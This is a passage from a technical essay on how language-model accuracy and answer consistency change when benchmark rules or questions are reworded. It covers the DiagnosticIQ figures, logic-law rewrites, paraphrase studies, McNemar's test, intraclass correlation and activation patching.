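| The outside temperature is below 80°F | "less than 80 Fahrenheit" |
| The cooling valve is more than 97% open | "nearly fully open", with "more than 97%" in brackets |
| The supply air is more than 3 degrees from its setpoint, if the setpoint is reporting | Missing |

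The rewritten rule keeps the meaning of the first two conditions. "Nearly fully open" would be too vague by itself, but the exact figure in brackets makes it precise. The fourth condition is missing, and it is arguably the most informative. The other three describe a unit that is cooling as hard as it can on a day that is not especially hot, and the fourth adds that the air leaving the unit is still at the wrong temperature. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the unit is failing or merely working hard.

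Suppose the options include "closed isolation valve", which would stop cold water from reaching the unit, and "setpoint too low", which would make the unit work harder than it should. With all four conditions, the closed valve is the better explanation because it accounts for air that is too warm despite an open cooling valve. The condition also covers air that is too cold, so even the full version leaves some doubt. With only three conditions, a low setpoint explains the readings about equally well. A model that weighs the evidence perfectly would then have to choose between two reasonable answers, only one of which would be marked correct.

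The effect is even clearer if a question asks whether the rule applies. If the first three conditions hold and the supply air is 1 degree from its setpoint, the original rule does not apply, but the three-condition version does. A model that evaluates the prose correctly answers yes and is marked wrong, because the answer key follows the original rule.

A model that has only learned to associate air handlers and open cooling valves with a particular repair would lose no accuracy in either case. The omission therefore lowers the accuracy of models that evaluate conditions, but not of those that match templates. The drop could still look like evidence of template matching, which is how De Silva and colleagues interpret the average loss of 4.2 points on their prose version.

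Omissions in about 8% of the questions would explain the entire average drop if each one reduced a model's chance of a right answer from 75% to 25%, the rate for guessing among four options. Most omissions would probably do less damage, so they would have to be more common to explain the drop.

The printed example alone does not show how often conditions were left out. Models tend to imitate the examples in a prompt, so this one may have led Mistral Large to leave conditions out. But Mistral Large may have kept every condition in the questions it rewrote, and the other examples may have been complete.

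Anyone with both versions of the questions could get a first estimate of how often the rewriting dropped a condition by comparing the numbers in each pair. In the printed example, the original contains 80, 97 and 3, but the prose version contains only 80 and 97, so this check would flag it. A person would have to look for dropped conditions that contain no numbers, such as "Economizer Mode" in another of the benchmark's prompts.

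A faithful version of the example is only slightly longer: "The air handler is running, the outside temperature is below 80°F, the cooling valve is more than 97% open and, if the setpoint is reporting, the supply air is more than 3°F above or below it." The words "above or below" matter because the original condition uses the absolute difference. A version that mentioned only air above the setpoint would pass the number check but omit half of the condition.

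## How much accuracy and consistency fall when rules are reworded

On most published tests, a language model's accuracy falls by a few percentage points when rules are reworded. De Silva and colleagues, for example, tested 17 models on the prose version of DiagnosticIQ and report an average loss of 4.2 points. Llama 3.3 70B lost the most (9.6 points), Claude Opus 4.6 lost 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing, and the small Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.7.

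De Silva and colleagues think the models use the list format to structure their reasoning. They cite a separate experiment in which three models gained 0.9 to 1.6 points when the prompt showed a rule's whole structure of "and"s and "or"s instead of a single scenario. But the fuller prompt also gives a model more information about what the rule covers, so the gain need not come from the format. The loss on the prose version could also come from missing content, since at least one of the rewritten examples left out a condition.

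### What survives a check of the DiagnosticIQ figures

The paper reports an average change of 4.2 points, but the 17 changes it lists average 3.95. The reported figure matches the average without Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers perhaps added to the table later. The appendix says that they did not run Opus 4.6 on the prose version, but the table gives it a score, so the text and the table probably come from different drafts.

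A larger discrepancy appears when we subtract each model's score on the main leaderboard from its score on the prose version. For most models, the result differs from the listed change. These are some of the clearest cases, all in macro accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy on prose | Change listed in the paper | Change from the main leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.6% | −2.0 | −2.0 |
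| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.8% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o1 | 64.5% | −4.3 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8% | −4.1 | +2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | −9.6 | −6.5 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 53.7% | −1.8 | −5.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.8% | −6.4 | −7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8% | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| Average of all 17 | 56.1% | −4.0 | −3.4 |

The figures agree exactly only for the two newest models. The researchers may have compared the older models with scores from an earlier run.

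By either calculation, at least 15 of the 17 models did worse on prose, the average loss was between 3.4 and 4.0 points, and the two newest Claude models had small losses. The ranking of the other models depends on the calculation. Granite 3.3 8B is one of the least affected models by one calculation and one of the more affected by the other, and Llama 3.3 70B has the largest loss only if the listed changes are correct.

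For Opus, the change to prose was a mild test. Expanding each question from four options to ten cost it 13.8 points.

### Lost accuracy and changed answers

A drop in accuracy is a net figure, so an answer that changes from right to wrong cancels out one that changes from wrong to right.

Suppose two models each answer ten true-or-false questions about rules, and both get the first seven right. A tester then rewords the rules without changing their meaning:

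| | Items 1–4 | Items 5–6 | Item 7 | Items 8–9 | Item 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, original wording | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 7 |
| Model A, reworded | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 6 |
| Model B, reworded | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 6 |

Both models' accuracy falls from 70% to 60% when the rules are reworded. But model A changes one answer and model B changes five, so model B depends much more on the wording.

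Accuracy falls by *a* − *b*, where *a* is the share of questions that go from right to wrong and *b* is the share that go from wrong to right. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers that change is *a* + *b*. For model B, *a* is 30% and *b* is 20%, so accuracy falls by 10 points and 50% of the answers change. When a question has more than two possible answers, a model can also replace one wrong answer with another, which increases the share of changed answers without affecting accuracy. The share of changed answers is therefore never smaller than the loss of accuracy and can be much larger.

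Many models give different answers to the same text when it is repeated, so some answers would change even if the rules were not reworded. A tester needs to rerun the original questions to measure how often this happens.

De Silva and colleagues report only accuracy for the prose version, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have given nearly the same answers to both versions or changed many answers in ways that cancelled out.

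### Rewriting rules with the laws of logic

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, measured accuracy and consistency on rules stated in the prompt. Each problem contains facts, a chain of rules, and a statement that the model must label true, false or uncertain. In one problem, Aurora studies cinema and does not collect videodisks. Under one rule, people who watch classics or study cinema can appreciate film history. Under the other, Aurora contributes to film preservation if she collects videodisks or appreciates film history. Because she studies cinema, she can appreciate film history and therefore contributes to film preservation.

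The researchers stored every rule as both a sentence and a formula. They rewrote the formulas with one of three laws and turned the results back into English, leaving the facts and the statement unchanged. De Morgan's law and the replacement of "if A then B" with "not A or B" appeared in the previous section. The third law, double negation, replaces A with "it is not the case that not A". In a mixed version, they picked a law at random for each step in the chain.

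OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B, all from 2025, were less accurate on the mixed version than on the original problems, by up to 20 points. They changed their answers on between 21.1% and 37.5% of the pairs.

Run-to-run noise explains little of this for Qwen3-Next, which changed only 2.6% of its answers when rerun on the original problems. Liu and colleagues report that, for every model, rewriting changed answers about 20 percentage points more often than a repeat run did. If that holds for the model that changed 37.5% of its answers, about 17% would have changed on a repeat run, so one model's noise can't be used to estimate another's.

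Adding the equivalence laws to the prompt, with a formula for each and advice on when to use it, raised Gemini Flash-Lite's score on the mixed version from 67.7% to 70.4% and lowered Qwen3-Next's from 66.9% to 66.1%. Lack of information about the laws was therefore probably not the main problem. A model may be able to state De Morgan's law and still make errors when applying it to a chain of negated rules.

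Some of the English is also ambiguous, which no list of laws can fix. One rewritten rule starts "It is not the case that Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history" and ends "or she contributes to film preservation". The researchers intend "not" to cover both videodisks and film history, but a reader could apply it only to the videodisks. Aurora does not collect any, so the rule would already be satisfied, nothing would follow about film preservation, and the right answer would be "uncertain" instead of "true". The paper doesn't report how many problems have this flaw, but it can occur whenever a rule whose conditions already contain an "or" is rewritten as "not A or B".

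### Are the rewritten rules just harder?

A model that loses accuracy on rewritten rules may be failing to recognize that they are equivalent to familiar ones, or the rewritten rules may be harder to work through, as the extra reasoning steps in the previous section's contrapositive suggest. Liu and colleagues argue for the first explanation because harder problems should mostly turn right answers into wrong ones, whereas the changes they found were split almost equally between right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right.

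In a comparison of o3's answers on the mixed version and the "not A or B" version, 12.5% went from right to wrong and 10.8% went from wrong to right. The two versions were therefore about equally hard for o3, with a difference of only 1.7 points. Because both are rewritten, this comparison can't show whether either is harder than the original.

The relevant comparison is between the original and mixed versions, where changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can't be equally common. If a model's accuracy falls by 20 points, then *a* − *b* is 20. Even if that model had the highest rate of change, 37.5%, *a* could be at most 28.75% and *b* at most 8.75%, so right answers would have turned wrong more than three times as often as the reverse. By the researchers' criterion, the mixed version looks harder.

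Comparing the rewritten versions with each other still gives useful evidence of sensitivity to wording. Qwen3-Next changed 19.2% of its answers between the mixed and "not A or B" versions, and 18.3% between the mixed and double-negation versions, compared with 2.6% from noise. These changes happen even when neither version is much harder overall, but difficulty could still play a part because different problems may be hard in each version.

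Asking a model whether the original and rewritten rules are equivalent would help to separate the explanations. If the model answers yes but gives different answers to the two problems, it has identified the equivalence but has trouble applying the rules.

Liu and colleagues also propose a training method called LoGIST, which converts each problem into a decision diagram, a branching chart that checks one fact at a time and ends in true or false. Equivalent rules produce the same diagram as long as the checks come in the same order. A separate network turns the diagram into numbers that the language model can use while it reasons. With one form of reinforcement learning, the method cut the share of answers that Llama 3.1 8B changed on the mixed version from 37.1% to 16.6%. Accuracy on that version rose only from 62.7% to 66.8%. Most of the benefit remained when an untrained copy of Llama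 wrote the formulas for the diagrams, even though many contained errors.

### Small models that may only have learned to say "true"

Bao and Fu (2026), in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, seem to find the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found, with models that handle rewritten rules almost perfectly but fail when the logic changes. They trained three small models on short chains of rules. In their example, Anne is green or blue, anyone green or blue is cold, cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are nice. The model judges whether each of four statements, such as "Anne is rough", is true or false.

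The researchers then changed the rules in several ways that the models had not seen in training. They applied a single law of logic, stacked two to five laws together, deleted a rule that the chain needed, or added a fact that contradicted the conclusions. The last column of this table shows the score of a program that always answers "true":

| Version | BERT | Qwen2-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B | Always "true" |
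|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One law | 99–100% | 95–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two to five laws | 100% | 64.5% | 99% | 100% |
| Needed rule deleted | 29.5% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Contradictory fact added | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column assumes that all the problems follow the printed example, in which every original answer is "true" and every answer after the contradiction is "false". It also assumes that the deleted rule is the one leading from cold to rough, so that only "Anne is cold" still follows. On those assumptions, the models did not need to learn when to answer "false", and TinyLlama's results almost exactly match those of a program that never answers "false".

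Bao and Fu describe the scores after deletion as close to chance, but guessing between true and false would give about 50%. They suggest that the models complete a familiar chain without checking that every link is present. The scores are consistent with this kind of template matching, but equally consistent with the simpler habit of answering "true" to everything. Adding statements that are false under the original rules would distinguish between these explanations.

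The high scores after a single rewrite are therefore weak evidence that the models understood the rewritten rules. The variants also cover all 100 problem groups, including the 80 whose original versions the models were trained on.

Qwen2's 64.5% is more informative. If the correct answer was still always "true", Qwen2 must have answered "false" for more than a third of the statements when several laws were combined. Its lowest score with a single law was 95%, on the "not A or B" form. Something about the wording clearly affected this model, and a test with only single rewrites would have barely shown the effect.

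The contradiction test has a questionable answer key. In standard logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so the rules don't determine the answer "false", which is a convention Bao and Fu adopted. A model would have to follow that convention to score above zero.

### Rewording general knowledge questions

Several studies have paraphrased ordinary exam questions. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) used ARC, a collection of school science questions divided into an easier and a harder set. Qwen2.5 and Mistral, two models with about 7 billion parameters each, answered questions paraphrased by the other model, with the answer options unchanged. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on the easier set and from 89% to 83% on the harder one. Mistral's fell from 84% to 74% and from 75% to 69%.

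The automatic checks on the paraphrases looked for problems such as empty or very short text, but did not test whether the meaning had changed. Navarro Carranza checked by hand and found that some paraphrases had added or dropped information, which probably makes the loss look larger than it is. But the program kept the original question when a paraphrase repeatedly failed the checks, which makes the loss look smaller.

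GPT-4o appears to be an exception. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models on about 100 MMLU questions and reports that paraphrasing raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.8% to 67.7%, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B each lost more than 13 percentage points. GPT-4o had written the paraphrases, and models tend to do better on paraphrases they wrote themselves.

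The gain may not be real, though, because the paper gives two figures for the six models' average accuracy on the original questions, 61.5% in a table organised by model and 66.0% in one organised by subject. Both tables give 54.5% for another version of the questions, which describes people and things instead of naming them.

The mismatch probably arises because the original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini come from a different set of questions. They are the only scores that don't correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 96.

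The model and subject tables would agree only if GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together had answered about 69% of the 96 original questions correctly, instead of the 56% in the model table. They answered 57% of the paraphrases correctly. With 69% correct on the original questions, GPT-4o could have improved on the paraphrases only if the smaller GPT-4o-mini had beaten it on the originals, which seems unlikely. The average loss from paraphrasing is 9.5 points using the subject table, compared with the 5.1 points that Reddy M and Karmakar report.

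DeepSeek-R1 is the only other model whose score rose, from 29% to 33%. Both scores are little better than guessing, although it scored 93% on ordinary medical exam questions in the study by Bedi and colleagues. Its gain means little because the low scores are most likely due to a fault in how the test collected its answers.

Even a sound result on ARC and MMLU would be only indirect evidence about reworded rules. Most of their questions require a model to recall something it learned in training, and it may recall a fact more easily in the wording it has seen before. A model has much less to recall when the prompt states a rule in full.

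### Many changes, little loss

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that accuracy can hide changes in a model's answers. It tested 13 models on several paraphrases of each question from two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. The models ran without random sampling, so their answers should vary only with the text.

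GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and checked that each one asked for the same information as the original. Another model then checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human reviewers looked at about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions matched in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the collection.

For each question, the researchers compared the result on the original wording with the most common result across all the wordings. Each model's accuracy differed by less than 5 points between the two on every collection, but the results differed on up to 23% of questions. Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% both ways on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, even though its result changed on 23.1% of them.

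Some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no answer. Faghih and colleagues graded each response to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a move between any two of these grades counts as a changed result. On the SimpleQA collection, Qwen3 1.7B changed its result on 21.8% of questions but got only about 1% right, so nearly all of those changes must have been between wrong answers and declining to answer.

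The mathematics results are easier to interpret because the grades appear to be simply right or wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the smallest Qwen3 model lost 2.4 points of accuracy and changed its result on 17.7% of questions. Solving for *a* and *b* as before gives about 10% of questions that went from right to wrong and nearly 8% that went from wrong to right, and the loss in accuracy is only the difference between the two.

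Stronger models' results changed much less. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original GSM8K problems and 93.6% when each problem was scored by its most common result across paraphrases, with changes on only 3.1% of problems. But this scoring hides mistakes on individual paraphrases. GPT-4.1 answered some wordings correctly and others incorrectly on 15% of problems, and its average accuracy over all wordings was 89.7%.

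Faulty paraphrases may account for some of that last drop. On GSM8K, all 13 models lost between 3 and 7 points by this average, though their original scores ranged from 63% to 95%. A few faulty paraphrases would produce a similar loss in every strong model. Faghih and colleagues report that their conclusions held under stricter checks, but the similar losses are a reason to inspect the wordings on which the strongest models fail before attributing the whole drop to the models.

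## Scoring pairs and counting independent rules

There are several ways to score matched questions, and they can give quite different impressions of the same model. Suppose a tester writes 200 multiple-choice questions about rules, inverts each rule, and gives a model both versions. In this invented example, the "old answer" is the one that was correct before the inversion:

| | Inverted: right | Inverted: old answer | Inverted: another wrong answer | Total |
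|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: right | 130 | 18 | 6 | 154 |
| Original: wrong | 10 | 9 | 27 | 46 |
| Total | 140 | 27 | 33 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 77% (154 of 200) to 70% (140 of 200). The other scores come from the same table:

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence rate, overall | old answers ÷ all pairs | 27 ÷ 200 = 13.5% |
| Persistence rate, items first answered correctly | old answers in the top row ÷ total of the top row | 18 ÷ 154 = 11.7% |
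| Both versions correct (consistency) | pairs right both times ÷ all pairs | 130 ÷ 200 = 65% |
| Right to wrong (*a*) | pairs that went from right to wrong ÷ all pairs | (18 + 6) ÷ 200 = 12% |
| Wrong to right (*b*) | pairs that went from wrong to right ÷ all pairs | 10 ÷ 200 = 5% |

Nine of the 27 old answers came from questions whose original version the model got wrong, so the rate among questions it first answered correctly is a better measure. The three DiagnosticIQ models had the same approximate rate on that measure. On yes-or-no questions, every wrong answer to the inverted version is the old answer, so the overall persistence rate equals the error rate on the inverted version.

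For a rewording, the useful scores are consistency, *a* and *b*.

### McNemar's test

Accuracy fell by 7 points in the example, but chance could produce a small loss even if both versions were equally hard. *McNemar's test* estimates how likely a difference at least this large would be if the versions were equally hard. It uses only the pairs where the model got one version right and the other wrong, because the 130 pairs it got right both times and the 36 it got wrong both times don't show which version is harder.

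If the versions were equally hard, each of the 34 changed pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other. The actual split was 24 to 10. A fair coin tossed 34 times gives a split at least that uneven 2.4% of the time (p = 0.024), so chance is an unlikely explanation. A common shortcut is to divide the squared difference by the number of changed pairs, (24 − 10)² ÷ 34 = 5.8, and look the result up in a table, which gives p = 0.016.

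The two calculations seldom disagree about whether a result is significant. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found one disagreement, in a comparison of two models on about 10,000 questions, where the shortcut gave p = 0.049 and the exact count gave p = 0.054. A tester should choose which calculation to use before seeing the results.

A tester who treated the two sets of answers as separate groups of 200 would get p = 0.11 and probably conclude that the change had no effect. Pairing helps because most questions are easy in both versions or hard in both, and comparing the two versions of each question removes that shared difficulty. Across 40 comparisons between models, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

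McNemar's test misses changes that cancel out, as does the drop in accuracy. If 24 pairs had changed in each direction, the test would show no difference.

### How much changes when nothing is edited

Some of the 34 changes in the example would probably have happened without any edit. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same 200 mathematics problems twice, without changing the model. They set its temperature to zero, which turns off deliberate randomness in its choice of words. Nine answers still went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. When they repeated the whole comparison, the rate of change ranged from 4.5% to 8%.

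The main cause was batching, in which a server processes many requests together. In another test, 16 of the 200 results changed when the researchers sent 64 requests at once, and four changed when they sent them one at a time. By comparison, only 2.6% of Qwen3-Next's answers changed in the repeat run by Liu and colleagues.

A repeat run provides a baseline for the changes after an edit. If the model in the example had the noise that Xu and colleagues found, 15 results (7.5%) would change on a repeat run, compared with 34 (17%) after the inversion. The difference of 9.5 percentage points is a rough estimate of the edit's effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls the repeat run a null test, because the true difference between two samples of the same model is zero.

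On average, a repeat run changes as many answers in one direction as in the other, so noise doesn't lower accuracy. But it raises both *a* and *b* and lowers consistency. A low consistency score alone therefore doesn't show that the wording caused the inconsistency.

A repeat run is too lenient a baseline for an inversion, because almost any edit changes some answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the result of the gender swap is little evidence of bias. Control edits like those of Wu and colleagues are a better baseline.

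Yang and colleagues use a *bootstrap* to test whether a targeted edit changes more answers than a harmless one. They draw questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, to build a new set of the same size. They compute both rates of change on the new set and repeat this 1,000 times. If the targeted edit has the higher rate in nearly every set, the difference is probably real. When they applied such comparisons to an earlier study of how medical models respond to a patient's gender and style of writing, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

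Running each version several times and averaging the results also reduces noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems. Two models must typically differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference, and by 8 points for a paired test. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. But averaging can't remove the noise from the choice of questions, which matters more when many of them come from the same rule.

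### What 44 questions about one rule are worth

Questions from one rule share equipment, a fault and much of their wording. A model will get most of them right or most of them wrong, depending on whether it has learned about that fault. After seeing a few of its answers, a tester can predict many of the others, so the remaining questions add little information.

Suppose each rule has *m* questions, and the score on each question (1 or 0) has variance σ². The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the correlation between the scores on two questions from the same rule. The sum of the *m* scores then has variance

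mσ² + m(m − 1) × ICC × σ²

where the second term covers every pairing of one question with another. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the average score for the rule:

(σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

If the questions were independent, the variance would be σ² ÷ m. The part in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which the shared rule multiplies the variance. The *effective sample size* is the number of questions divided by the design effect.

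The design effect is 1 when the ICC is 0, so every question counts in full, and *m* when the ICC is 1, so all the questions about a rule count as one. For values in between, the questions about a rule count as at most 1 ÷ ICC independent questions, however many the tester writes. The same limit applies when a model rates one item repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item counted as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

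De Silva and colleagues apply the formula to the 5,180 selection questions in DiagnosticIQ. The questions come from 118 rules, or about 44 per rule, and the paper reports an average ICC of 0.896. The design effect is then 1 + 43 × 0.896, or about 40, so the 5,180 questions provide only about as much information as 130 independent ones.

The paper also calculates 95% confidence intervals from the average score on each rule. Their average half-width is 4.1 points, compared with 1.3 when every question counts as independent. The intervals are therefore 3.2 times as wide, which corresponds to a design effect of about 10 because width grows with the square root of the variance. An ICC of 0.896 implies a design effect of 40, which would make them about six times as wide.

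Other figures in the paper also point to a lower correlation. With an ICC near 0.9, a model would get nearly every rule either completely right or completely wrong, but this happened in only 7.3% of cases. The standard deviation of accuracy across rules is 0.222, which gives a variance of 0.049. Chance accounts for about 0.005 of that, leaving 0.044. A single right-or-wrong score has a variance of about 0.24 at the models' typical accuracy, and dividing 0.044 by 0.24 gives an ICC of roughly 0.2.

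| ICC | Design effect | 5,180 questions are worth | Intervals are wider by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,180 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 540 | 3.1 |
| 0.896 | 39.5 | 131 | 6.3 |

The reported 0.896 is close to the share of the variance between rule averages that is not due to chance (0.044 ÷ 0.049, or about 0.9), which the researchers may have used by mistake. If so, the questions provide about as much information as 500 independent ones, and the published intervals are still sound because they don't depend on the ICC.

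Adding rules to a test makes its scores more precise than adding the same number of questions to existing rules. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on school arithmetic problems generated by a program from templates. Across random selections of 100 problems, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. By the same reasoning, if the ICC in DiagnosticIQ is 0.2, using ten questions per rule instead of 44 would make the intervals only about 13% wider.

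The shortage of rules matters most for macro accuracy. Four of the 16 kinds of equipment (fans, lighting, backup power supplies and one type of heat exchanger) have only one rule each, so a quarter of that score depends on four rules.

### Comparing rule by rule

A test can detect fairly small differences between models even when the interval for each model is wide. A rule that is hard for one model is usually hard for another, so subtracting their scores rule by rule removes much of the variation. The same applies to one model's scores before and after an edit.

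De Silva and colleagues compare their top two models this way and get p = 0.51, so the test can't separate them. The second model is apparently Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averages 75.0% per rule, compared with 75.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Based on the published test statistic, the standard error of this difference is about 1.3 points, compared with about 2.9 for an unpaired test. The paired test could therefore detect a gap of about 2.6 points, while an unpaired test would need a gap of 5.6.

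Treating all 5,180 questions as independent gives p = 0.15, so that test doesn't separate the top two models either. But ignoring which questions share a rule can make a weak result look strong. A chess-style rating in the same paper seems to put Opus clearly ahead of GPT-5.4, with intervals that don't overlap, because the researchers resampled questions instead of rules.

The design effect for a paired comparison should come from the intraclass correlation (ICC) of the differences between the two models' scores, not from one model's scores. *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports that 2,400 answers to 120 prompts were equivalent to only 407 independent answers. But all four of its models answered the same prompts, which made comparisons between the models more precise, so widening the confidence intervals for those comparisons would have been a mistake.

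That ICC is often close to zero, though not always. Kotawala compared neighbouring models on a large exam benchmark with 14 subjects. One pair differed mainly in particular subjects, which produced a design effect of 31.5. Detecting that gap reliably would take 13,621 questions instead of 432. An edit to rules could also produce a large design effect if it mostly made one kind of rule harder, such as rules with exceptions.

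A bootstrap over whole rules handles this without a formula for the ICC. For DiagnosticIQ, a tester would draw 118 rules at random, allowing repeats, and include every question pair belonging to each rule drawn. If a rule comes up twice, its pairs count twice. The tester then computes the loss of accuracy, or the persistence rate, on those pairs and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Kaplan does this with questions that each have six paraphrases, resampling whole questions so the paraphrases stay together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides formulas for paired and clustered standard errors that serve the same purpose.

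The method needs a reasonable number of rules. When Qiu tried it on programming tasks from only two software projects, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one project, they never did. A bootstrap over DiagnosticIQ's 118 rules should work well, but one over its four cooling-tower rules would not.

### Why accuracy varies so much between rules

If all rules were equally hard for a model with 75% accuracy, chance alone would give its scores on individual rules a standard deviation of about 0.07. The observed standard deviation, averaged over 30 models, is 0.222. De Silva and colleagues describe the scores as "sharply bimodal", meaning that they cluster at the two extremes. They interpret this as evidence that models recognise the shapes of some rules and not others, but accept that recognition explains only part of the pattern.

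The scores are less bimodal than that description suggests. On the paper's measure of bimodality, the average model scores 0.439, below the conventional threshold of 0.555. On average, only 18.8% of rules have an accuracy of either at most 10% or at least 90%.

Another, simpler explanation for the spread is that some rules require knowledge the model lacks. For example, a model that didn't know how a wrongly angled vane affects airflow would fail most of the questions about that fault, however carefully it compared the readings.

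The paper tests its interpretation by simulating models for which every rule is equally hard. Real models score at least 90% on more rules than the simulated ones do, by a median ratio of 10 to 1. This shows that some rules are harder than others, which both explanations predict. The ratio is highest for weak models, but uneven difficulty would also produce that pattern. If every rule were equally hard, a weak model would almost never reach 90% on a rule, so even a few easy rules make the ratio very large.

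The nine engineers who took the test also did much better on some questions than on others. Their average accuracy was 45%, so if all 40 questions had been equally hard, the chance of all nine missing a given question would have been about 0.5%. We would then expect all nine to miss about 0.2 questions, but they missed 12. At least six engineers answered another 19 questions correctly. Missing knowledge or a doubtful answer key would explain this variation without any template matching.

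Qiu warns against inferring causes from this kind of pattern. The design-effect formula describes how much scores cluster, whatever the reason. It also fitted mathematics problems grouped by subject and difficulty, although the problems in a group had no common source. In the programming tasks, adjusting for difficulty lowered the typical ICC from 0.034 to 0.012.

A better test would invert the rules that a model almost always gets right, using only inversions that experts have confirmed. A model that matches templates should keep its old answers on these rules, while one that knows the faults should change them. Stating the link between readings and repairs in the prompt would also help. If accuracy were still just as uneven, missing knowledge could not be the main cause.

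### Consistency on reformatted questions

In DiagnosticIQ Pert, the variant that reformats each question, no model answered both versions correctly for more than 51.5% of questions. De Silva and colleagues present this as evidence of brittleness. But a model can't get both versions right more often than it gets either one right, and this variant uses the harder ten-option questions, on which the best model scores 59.7%.

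The table compares the published consistency scores with each model's ordinary accuracy. The last column divides the share of questions that were right both times by accuracy on the original wording:

| Model | Original wording | After the edits | Right both times | Right answers that stayed right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.7% | 58.4% | 51.5% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 59.9% | 48.0% | 82% |
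| Qwen3.6 35B | 56.9% | 57.3% | 46.0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 52.5% | 44.9% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.1% | 45.1% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Granite 4 Small | 20.0% | 15.2% | 8.0% | 40% |

Even if the edits had not affected Gemini at all, its consistency would have been about 60%. Most of the gap between 51.5% and 100% therefore comes from questions it gets wrong in their original wording. The table leaves out two Mistral models because their published figures are impossible. Mistral Medium, for example, is reported to answer 21.1% of the edited questions correctly, but both versions of 34.0%.

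After the edits, Opus's accuracy rose by about one point, but it went from right to wrong on 10.7% of questions and from wrong to right on 11.9%. The paper reports no repeat run of the unedited questions, so it is unclear how many of these changes came from the edits and how many were noise.

Clustering also affects which losses count as significant. The paper marks Gemini's loss of 1.25 points as significant at the 5% level, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.009 if all 6,690 questions are independent. But each rule has about 57 questions, so an intraclass correlation of only 0.02 in the differences would double the variance and raise p to about 0.07. GPT-5.4's loss of 5 points would remain clearly significant after the same correction.

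## Testing the condition check inside the model

A model that keeps its old answer after an inversion may have misjudged the condition, or it may have judged it correctly and still given the wrong answer. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) distinguishes these as failures of judgment and failures of expression. The output is the same in both cases, so counting answers can't tell them apart. Researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can examine the calculation between the prompt and the answer.

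### Copying activations from one run into another

A language model passes each token of its input through a stack of *layers*, about 30 to 50 in most of the models discussed here. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Each layer updates these numbers, partly by drawing on earlier tokens, and the last token's activations after the final layer determine the next word.

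*Activation patching* tests how activations affect a model's answer. Suppose a researcher runs a model on the valve rule twice, with readings of 85 and 75 degrees, and saves the activations from the 75-degree run (the *donor*) at one layer and one token. The researcher then repeats the 85-degree run, replacing its activations at that layer and token with the saved ones. If the answer changes from yes to no, the copied activations carry something that the answer depends on. This could be the temperature, the result of the condition check (false), or the word "no".

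Training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a fact from the activations, takes less computation. But a fact can be readable without affecting the answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, asked models questions such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where the unstated condition is that the car has to be there. Probes correctly identified whether the condition applied 94.5% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 88% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied in activations from a prompt that stated the condition. This typically multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 in Qwen3-14B and hardly changed them in GPT-OSS-20B. They copied activations at only one layer, so GPT-OSS-20B may use the information elsewhere. The probes may also have detected differences in wording between the two kinds of prompt.

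### Separating the judgement from the answer

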